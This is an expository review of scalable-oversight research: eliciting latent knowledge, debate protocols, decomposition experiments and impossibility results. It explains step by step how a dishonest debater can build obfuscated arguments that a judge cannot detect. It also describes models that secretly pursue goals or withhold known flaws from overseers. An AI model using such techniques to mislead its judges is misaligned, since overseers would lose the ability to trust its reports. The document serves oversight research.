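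A reply from August 2022, *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, points out that this objection concerns only the amount of computing required. (IDA is another name for iterated amplification.) Someone with a valuable diamond could pay more for a vault built on debate, or have AI systems debate each action before the vault takes it. The reply accepts that cost matters more when AI companies are racing each other.

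The reply is correct that the objection doesn't show that no explanation exists. The dispute is therefore about the length condition, and its outcome depends on how the system's cost grows with the predictor's, which nobody has measured. Developers might accept a system that costs five times as much as the predictor, but they would find it much harder to accept one whose cost grows with the square or cube of the predictor's.

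### Teaching people what the model learned

Christiano's other response, also from 2020, was learning the prior. Developers would search for background notes that let a person predict as well as the model, instead of asking the model to report what it knows. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using photographs of dogs as an example.

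In her example, all the huskies in the labelled photographs are standing on snow, while some in the new photographs are standing on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky", which works perfectly until the snow is gone. Learning the prior looks for written instructions Z that maximise

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that someone following them would give photograph x its known label y. The sum runs over all the labelled photographs. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" explain those labels equally well, so the sums are equal. People find the first description far more plausible, so it gets the higher score.

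People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labels. The step from snow to grass therefore relies on human ideas about what a dog breed is, and the model only has to copy human answers on photographs like the ones people labelled. To save human time, other models learn to predict the two kinds of human judgement in the formula.

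The method depends on finding instructions that contain everything a network could have learned and that a person can use. Barnes notes that searching through long texts is difficult, and that people might need debate or amplification to find the relevant parts. She is more concerned that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words efficiently. For example, to label photographs from text alone, a blind person would have to do a huge number of calculations on individual pixels. The task would be much easier with a neural network whose parts had labels such as "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat". But someone would have to check that the labels were correct, and it is unclear what labels would help a person understand protein folding.

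Christiano and colleagues describe a further difficulty, ontology mismatch, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The instructions that predict best might describe only atoms, or patterns that correspond to nothing in human thought, with no mention of diamonds or robbers. People could then use them to predict what the camera will show and still be unable to say whether the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues hope that someone who could inspect such a model in detail might recognise which parts correspond to the diamond, but they have no general procedure for doing so.

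Barnes considers it an open question whether there is a human-understandable version of everything a given network knows. That is close to asking whether the existence condition holds, so learning the prior can't establish the condition, but it would give people a way to search for the missing arguments if they exist.

### What became of these replies

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why it was hard. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they worked, held a competition that drew 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem. ARC awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

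The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later introduced a different approach, using the same vault example. The idea is to learn why the predictor normally predicts a diamond on camera, and to raise an alarm when it makes that prediction for a different reason. People wouldn't need to understand how a thief had tampered with the camera, because the unusual reason would be enough to make them suspicious.

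By 2026 this approach was mostly on hold. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to turn it into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's behavior from its weights, without running it on samples. It hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model has never done so in a test, and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

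This work also shows that seeing the AI's whole computation may help little. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

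Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as a bet on two claims. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every regularity in how a computation behaves has a good explanation. The second, which he gives a less than even chance, is that explanations of neural networks are practical to find. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. The two claims resemble the existence and length conditions, but ARC would feed its explanations to an algorithm, so a person might never be able to read them. Success would make AI safer without showing that people can check what AI knows.

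*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether the explanations would cover the right things. A model that secretly pursues its own goals may perform just as well in training as one that doesn't, so an explanation of its performance could leave out those goals.

Experiments have made more progress on the narrower question of whether models hold knowledge they don't express, and it seems they do. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work on "quirky" language models, in which researchers could recover correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its stated answers were wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites similar results, along with evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. But the researchers in these tests already knew the right answers. A method that passes could still fail on questions where nobody knows the answer,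 which are the ones that matter for ELK.

The tests may also have been too easy. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke and Bhatnagar (October 2026) argued that existing test models fall short in several ways. They trained new models to look for security flaws in software and to keep quiet about a flaw only when the model thinks the overseer doesn't know about it. The models also had to resist attempts to extract the answer while remaining able to find flaws. The strongest resisted far better than earlier test models, which gives researchers a more realistic problem to work on.

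Theoretical work still tends to set aside the hardest case, in which the AI's concepts don't match people's. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives ELK a formal definition, but assumes that developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables. It raises the question of what would count as an honest answer if a question referred to something with no counterpart in the AI's picture of the world. Without a solution, developers have to hope that honesty learned on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't.

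### Claims that verification is impossible

Some researchers argue that no method could verify advanced AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do.

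The proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing described in 1936 when he showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker. Given any program, they could build an AI that runs the program in the background and does something forbidden as soon as the program stops. The AI would be safe exactly when the program never stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, a perfect safety checker can't exist.

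*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies this reasoning to scalable oversight. It shows that even an algorithm with access to the results of debate, or of either of two later versions of debate, couldn't decide for every AI and environment whether the AI would ever do something bad.

These theorems concern a single method that must give the right answer for every possible program, whereas a judge usually has to assess only one output. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file, but a reviewer can read a ten-line function with no loops, no delete command and no calls to other code, and see that it won't delete anything. The theorems also don't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "can't tell". A checker that approves only programs with a safety proof it can follow will reject many safe programs, but it will never approve a dangerous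 one if its rules are sound. *Core Safety Values* itself notes that ordinary debates have bounded length, so checking one by replaying it always finishes.

Real computers also have finite memory, so the halting problem can be solved for any particular machine. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed, finite system, but adds that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and that checking even one may be as hard as the hardest problems in PSPACE. A judge working alone couldn't do a check that hard. The difficulty is less clearly a problem for debate, since the 2018 theorem covers all of PSPACE if the debaters are perfect. Real debaters aren't perfect, so in practice debate again depends on how long the argument is and whether anyone can find its flaws.

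Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is more relevant to the existence condition. Any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements without a proof. If the questions included every statement of arithmetic, some correct answers would have no argument within a given system. But oversight needs arguments only for the answers an AI gives, and an AI has no general method for finding unprovable truths either.

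The impossibility results matter more when developers want a guarantee about everything a system will ever do. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. Developers need something close to that guarantee if they approve an AI once and then let it change its own code for a year, but not if they review each pull request before merging it.

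## Finding the flawed step in a long argument

Reviewing each pull request before merging it removes the need for a permanent guarantee, but someone still has to find any bugs. Suppose the argument that a change is safe has 10,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and a person can judge any single step correctly. A reviewer who checks 100 steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one. They would have to check 9,500 steps to have a 95 per cent chance.

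A reviewer who finds no error has learned almost nothing. If sound and flawed arguments were equally common, 100 checks that found no error would raise the chance that this argument is sound from 50 per cent to about 50.3 per cent. Random checks work much better when an argument fails only if many of its steps are false. If 500 of the 10,000 steps were false, 100 checks would find at least one more than 99 per cent of the time.

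### Writing out the whole argument

In debate, an opponent looks for the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that this can work when the honest debater has limited computing power. In their protocol, Alice carries out a list of instructions and writes down every result, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge decides the debate by checking that step.

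If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake somewhere. Bob can find it by carrying out the same instructions and looking for the first result that differs from hers. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, whereas in the 2018 theorem the honest debater might also have needed an exponential search.

The judge reads only the part of Alice's record that Bob points to. The formal version of this relies on cross-examination, which lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater. Barnes and Christiano introduced it to stop debaters from changing what they meant. Suppose Alice says that a function handles "all normal inputs", and Bob later finds an input that breaks it. Alice could reply that this input isn't normal. But a copy of Alice, saved when she made the statement, has to say whether the input is normal without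 knowing how the debate continued. If the copy's answer contradicts hers, Bob can show the judge. With unlimited computing power on both sides, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has evidence that may be exponentially long.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people disagree. Alice might claim that 75 per cent of people would see a clear flaw in a study. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls people and compares the result with her figure. This works when small errors in such percentages have little effect on the conclusion, as with an average of many answers. It fails when the question is whether the number of people who answered "yes" is odd, because one changed answer reverses the result.

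The number of people to poll doesn't grow with the length of the task, but the published protocol's constants, though good enough for a proof, make it far too large to be practical. Settling one objection takes about 20 million answers, even if errors in the percentages don't grow on their way to the conclusion.

People take part only during training. Once the system is in use, the two models still debate, but developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

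This protocol requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For the pull request, she would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The written-out argument may be far longer than the AI's own solution, so Alice may be unable to produce it.

### Following a single path

Recursive debate is meant to avoid writing out the whole argument. Alice splits her claim into ten subclaims, Bob picks one that he thinks is false, and Alice splits that one into ten more. After ten rounds they reach a leaf, a subclaim that isn't split further, and the judge checks it. The full tree has ten billion leaves, but Alice has written only 100 subclaims.

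The saving depends on Bob picking a false subclaim every time. If the tree has one false leaf and he picks at random, he reaches it once in ten billion debates. In the 2018 debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half of the range had the wrong count, because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, he could repeat Alice's work. But in a recursive debate between debaters with limited computing power, perhaps nobody has done the work at the bottom of the tree, and Alice may be asserting answers she never computed.

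Alice can exploit this with RSA-2048, a number that is known not to be prime but has no known factors. She claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can't reliably tell which subclaim is false unless he can factor the number, so he can honestly say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

Alice can say the same about Bob's argument. He defends the true answer with a proof that the primality test works, and she replies that one of his lemmas must be wrong, though she can't tell which. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, and so is almost every step the judge checks in Alice's argument. In this example the judge can settle the dispute by reading all of Bob's proof, because it is short. If the honest argument were also too long to read, the judge would see two long arguments with no visible errors,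 and each debater would claim that the other's was wrong without being able to say where.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people. The questions were physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The first judges, recruited online, often judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. Later judges had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

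The dishonest debaters kept finding ways around the rules, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them:

- **Evasion.** Debaters steered away from the weak parts of their arguments. Under the new rules, each side lists its claims and the debate moves to one disputed claim.
- **Looping.** A debater could return to the same question indefinitely, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. Choosing where the debate goes next now costs a small part of the debater's score.
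- **False confidence.** If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 per cent looks better than an honest one 98 per cent of the time. The new scoring makes the rare miss expensive enough to cancel this advantage.
- **Shifting meanings.** Nobody can save a copy of a person for cross-examination. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the questions instead.

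These changes didn't stop obfuscated arguments. To build one, a debater defending a wrong answer looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps to defend the wrong answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each claim in the same way.

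The method is easiest to see in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement that the debater thinks has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The debater asserts

1. A
2. A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true).

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second, since F is false. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and asserts

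1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.

If A is true, then B ⇒ A and ¬B ⇒ A are both true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. A ⇒ F can be split the same way. Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false, so after 14 rounds there are 16,384 claims with one error, and the debater never needs to know which claim is false.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an argument like this for every physics question they studied, and nothing obvious would distinguish it from an honest one. Honest arguments were also long, and one tree already had around 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. The widest disagreement about any leaf was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

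This evidence comes from worked examples. Barnes and Christiano didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, and they don't say how often such arguments succeed. But the obstacle they describe would remain even if some experts became suspicious. A physicist might feel from experience that an argument approaches the problem in an unnaturally messy way, but have no way to prove this to a layperson in a debate.

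Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it. A problem is in MA if two things hold for some polynomial-time checker that may use random numbers:

- When the answer is "yes", there is a proof of polynomial length that the checker accepts with a probability above 2/3.
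- When the answer is "no", the checker accepts any supposed proof with a probability below 1/3.

MA is therefore NP with a checker that can use randomness. In practice, the debaters would have to be able to write out the entire argument. If they can, the elaborate rules add little, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step of both arguments. The original hope was that a debate could settle a question by exploring a small part of a tree too large for anyone to write out.

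Barnes and Christiano saw an exception for arguments so robust that only many flaws could overturn them, but they thought many important decisions would have no argument that was short enough or robust enough. Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree of subquestions can look just like a good one unless someone expands all of it.

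### Asking questions with planted answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to expose a debater who is bluffing. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen, so he knows the product's factors. He then asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says no when there is one, Bob has shown that Alice makes claims of this kind without knowing whether they are true.

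The copy could say "I don't know", and nobody has found a precise way to say when two questions are similar enough for that answer to count against Alice. For some problems, Bob also can't plant an answer. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only practical way to get a particular output is to try inputs until one works. Bob can plant an answer if he may choose the required output, because he can pick an input first and compute its output, but if the problem fixes the output in advance, he has to solve it himself.

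### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented in its corrected form in July 2026 no longer requires Bob to find the error. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a starting reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
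2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply for the current claim. If they imply a different figure from Bob's earlier one, Alice gains points in proportion to the gap when she predicted its direction, and loses points when she predicted the opposite.
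5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2. At the last step, a human verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the points at stake increase with each round. If Alice is honest but loses points early, she can therefore win back more later, when Bob contradicts himself or the human judge contradicts him.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true. One is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. This implies that the main claim is false, which is consistent with the low probability he gives it. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 90 per cent is too low. If a person then judges it, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so her average gain is zero.

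Now suppose Alice is right. She supports her claim with three tests, any two of which would be enough, and all three pass. Bob wants to keep his probability for the claim at 50 per cent. To stay consistent, he has to give at least one test no more than a two-in-three chance of passing. Alice picks that test, a person sees that it passes, and she gains at least a third of a point. If Bob instead gives each test an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, the claim has a 97.2 per cent chance of being true, which contradicts his earlier 50 per cent.

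The protocol's main requirement is stability, which limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For the three tests, ρ is 1.5. For a claim supported by 66 of 99 papers, when a majority is enough, ρ is just under 4. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10 per cent doubt about each can add up to certainty that one of them is false.

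Stability explains why the protocol rejects some correct arguments. Suppose Alice honestly defends a true claim with ten subclaims that must all hold. Bob can give the same answer as before, that one of them is false and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice gains 0.1 points every time, whereas a dishonest Alice averages zero, so honesty scores slightly better. But the difference shrinks tenfold with each further level of splitting. After ten levels, detecting it in training would take on the order of ten billion debates, as many as the tree has leaves. A ten-level tree built from two-out-of-three arguments has 59,049 leaves, but the difference is detectable after roughly 58 debates.

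When an argument is less stable than the protocol allows, Alice loses on average even if she is right. She can still win if she finds one stable argument for the same answer and knows whether each subclaim in it is true. Stability matters only for completeness. Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, and developers can see that something has gone wrong because Alice's average payoff stays below a known threshold.

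The main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error caused by its definition of stability. That definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition uses the overall chance that each subclaim is true.

The corrected theorem does not yet provide a training method. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, and for 99 papers it has 90 digits. The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find it. Bob's strategy also depends on the one Alice has already adopted, and it is guaranteed to work only on average across questions.

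When the protocol appeared in 2025, one commenter praised the formal work but doubted that it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments in recursive schemes by much. People could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and the commenter didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. A better protocol would also accept long, unstable arguments when the debaters can quickly recognise a bad step, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma.

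The protocol's developers replied that the result was still a significant advance for anyone who had feared that obfuscation would get false claims accepted. They said that an argument can make up for low stability by being small, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals who is dishonest. They agreed that more experiments were needed, because most of those since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The commenter is right that an honest proof with thousands of essential steps still loses, but a false proof of the same kind now loses too, without Bob having to solve an intractable problem.

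### What later protocols add

In February 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time* counted how many bits the judge has to read when both debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the address of a result he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's result, and the two values that went into it. A computation with a trillion operations has 40-bit addresses, so the judge reads only about 43 bits. The finding doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because it assumes Bob can always find the error. The judge also follows a fixed, known procedure, and how much work it takes to consult human values remains an open question.

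*How to Avoid Debate*, from July 2026, proposes methods that don't need an opposing AI. It argues that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of which argues for the truth, and that developers may not be able to guarantee either condition. In one version, a single AI uses a cryptographic code to commit itself to a complete list of questions for the human judge and the answers it says the judge would give. The AI then proves that its conclusion follows from this list, and the judge checks some of the answers at random. This works only if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small share of the answers are wrong. If errors in up to 1 per cent of the answers can't change the conclusion, a false conclusion requires errors in more than 1 per cent, and 300 random checks will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

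Another version drops the robustness requirement and needs only one question to the oracle. It assumes, however, that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. Developers can encode a database to have this structure, but there is no reason to think human judgement has it.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on developers' control of the computer on which the AI runs. The developers save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Its answer to one question then can't depend on the others, so it can't change its account to suit the questioning. This serves much the same purpose as cross-examination, but needs no second AI or cryptography. Like the random-checking protocol from July, the method requires a robust conclusion, and it fails if the model can store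 notes somewhere that the developers don't restore.

Guan and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier stood in for the human judge and guessed the digit from six visible pixels. The computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million such guesses. The checker typically needed about 76 of the classifier's answers, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. At the largest size, the checker took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation, while the model giving the proof took about 60 times as long as running it. The test shows that the protocol runs efficiently, but it doesn't show how often real arguments are as robust as a majority vote over millions of similar guesses, which is a very favourable case.

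The protocols make different assumptions about the AI systems, the argument and the human-judgement oracle:

| Protocol | AI systems | Argument | Human-judgement oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater who can carry out every step | Fully written out | Fixed answers, or answers that vary with known frequencies if the conclusion isn't too sensitive |
| Prover-estimator debate | Debaters of similar ability | Stable | Fixed answers |
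| Debate with few queries | Debaters with unlimited computing power | Any problem in PSPACE | None, since the judge follows a known procedure |
| Single-prover protocols | One AI, which may be dishonest | Robust, unless the oracle is a polynomial | Fixed answers, which follow a polynomial in one version |
| Rewinding | One AI, which may be dishonest but whose state developers can restore | Robust | Fixed answers |
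| Instance-optimal debate | An Alice who can solve the subclaims and a Bob who understands how they fit together | Stable | Fixed answers, available only by asking |

These protocols treat any answer from a human-judgement oracle as correct, so they can't by themselves handle a judge who makes mistakes.

The instance-optimal protocol in the last row, from Li and colleagues, is the one in which Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. At each level he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one, so over d levels he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose every claim in a tree three levels deep rests on 66 of 99 papers. The tree has 970,299 leaves, but 300 runs of the debate would catch a false claim more than 99 per cent of the time.

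This protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. For the 10,000-step argument in which every step is essential, any method that reaches the right verdict 90 per cent of the time needs at least 8,000 questions, including those Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate fits within this limit because Bob does nearly all of the checking and the judge answers only one question.

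A better protocol would have to use more than the judge's answers. The most powerful known methods examine the code of the computation they check, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this for human judgement. They leave open whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. For mathematics, where a single bad step can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer checks in full. Debate would then only have to handle claims that rest on less exact evidence.

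## Whether steps checked separately add up to a sound conclusion

A judge can assess every step of an argument correctly and still accept a false conclusion if something important was not visible at any single step. The composition condition is the assumption that this does not happen. Recursive decomposition relies heavily on this condition because nobody in the scheme reads the whole task.

The simplest way to combine separate verdicts is the weakest-link rule, under which a claim passes only if every step in its argument passes. Strong steps then can't make up for a bad one. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting claims into parts for automated fact-checking, describes how a model that judges a claim as a whole can approve it because two of its three parts have strong support, even though the evidence contradicts the third.

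If an argument passes only when every step passes, longer honest arguments fail more often. If judges pass each sound step 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, an argument with 20 sound steps passes only 12 per cent of the time. But the same rule can be too lenient when judges estimate how likely each step is to be true and pass any step above 50 per cent. Five independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely to be true would all pass, but the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent.

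### Ought's film reviews

In 2020 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the weakest-link rule with human judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument tree supporting the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

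The judges saw each step without the rest of the tree or the review. Some rated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Others checked the link between the subclaims and the main claim by rating how likely the main claim would be if all its subclaims were true. At least four people rated each step.

Each tree came in three versions. The main analysis used the 49 trees that had enough ratings, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, which together received 2,722 judgements. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct.

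| Depth | What the tree contained | Judgements | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 826 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | The claim and quotations | 344 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | The claim, subclaims and quotations | 1,552 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

At depth 0 the method had perfect precision, but it accepted only two claims. At depth 1 it accepted 11 claims, 9 of them true. At depth 2 it also accepted 11, of which 10 were true, and rejected 14 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51 per cent. Ought says its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 really differ.

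These figures also overstate performance, because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data. For each depth, it chose a percentile of the judges' ratings and a threshold that the rating at that percentile had to exceed. It chose the pair that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. At depth 2 this was the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent, so a step passed only if its lowest rating was above about 23 per cent.

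Other reasonable choices of percentile and threshold gave much worse results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision at depth 2 fell to 60 per cent and accuracy to 59 per cent, while recall rose to 50 per cent. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent, precision was again 60 per cent, recall 25 per cent and accuracy 55 per cent. Judges disagreed so widely about the same step that Ought called the method brittle. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often separate checking works, but the individual mistakes in it are informative.

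### A quotation that misleads on its own

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Two quotations from a review supported it: "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Read alone, they make the claim fairly plausible. But other remarks in the review suggest that the critic was using "kids" and "brats" for immature people in their twenties. One of the group, for instance, is a college graduate.

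Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The second expert had about 200 characters for a rebuttal. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread through a review of about 5,000 characters, and no short quotation could rebut the first one. A judge who gives the claim a 60 per cent probability has read the evidence correctly, so the judgement condition holds for that step even though the conclusion is false.

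Ought proposed letting the opponent explain the problem in their own words. An explanation such as "The critic means immature adults" is short enough, but a judge who hasn't read the review can't confirm it. It would need its own supporting evidence, which would make the tree larger.

In another case the judges missed an error in the link between the steps. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. A more careful judge could have noticed that gap without reading the review.

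Splitting a task loses context, as in the first case, if two versions of the whole task would give a worker the same piece but require different answers. Reviews of a film about teenagers and a film about childish adults could both contain the sentence about rich kids, so no judge, however able, could tell from that sentence alone which film the review was about.

Fact-checkers have the same difficulty with claims that are true but misleading. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that valid steps from true premises can produce a statement that leads readers to infer something false. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced a test made of texts whose individual claims are all correct but whose overall story is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no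 criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim into small parts preserves its truth.

Splitting a claim into parts helps when each part comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by about 0.06 on a dataset with evidence matched to each part. On another dataset, without matched evidence, splitting lowered F1 by about 0.07.

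### The relay and the book summaries

The film-review experts built their trees after reading everything. In an earlier Ought experiment, from 2018, people had to find the decomposition themselves. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. Each problem would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

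The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code, which nobody found in ten minutes. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. That player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans were cautious about the result because the players were inexperienced and there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone. The total effort was 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Many chains therefore probably stopped too early to show whether they could solve the problem.

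OpenAI's book-summary project fixed its decomposition in advance, so it did not have to search for one. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a program to cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. A version of the language model GPT-3 then summarised the passages and combined the summaries level by level. To reduce the loss of context, the model also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book. Reading a whole book took a person over 12 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller labelling tasks.

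Labellers compared each summary only with the text the model received. At the higher levels this text was a set of earlier summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could still be rated highly. Errors built up, and people who had read the books rated the final summaries significantly lower than labellers rated any of the separate stages. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some written by people, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

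In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, working from the passage, called it a marriage proposal. A labeller with the same passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up from details too small to include in any chapter summary, such as a slowly growing resentment. Every chapter summary could then be accurate, and the book summary would still miss the theme.

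### A million steps without an error

Models have since completed far longer tasks by breaking them into small steps. One is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used a separate call to a small language model for each move and made every move correctly.

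It did so by voting. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes, and threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a model gets a step right with probability p, a lead of k votes is required, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of completing s steps without error is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

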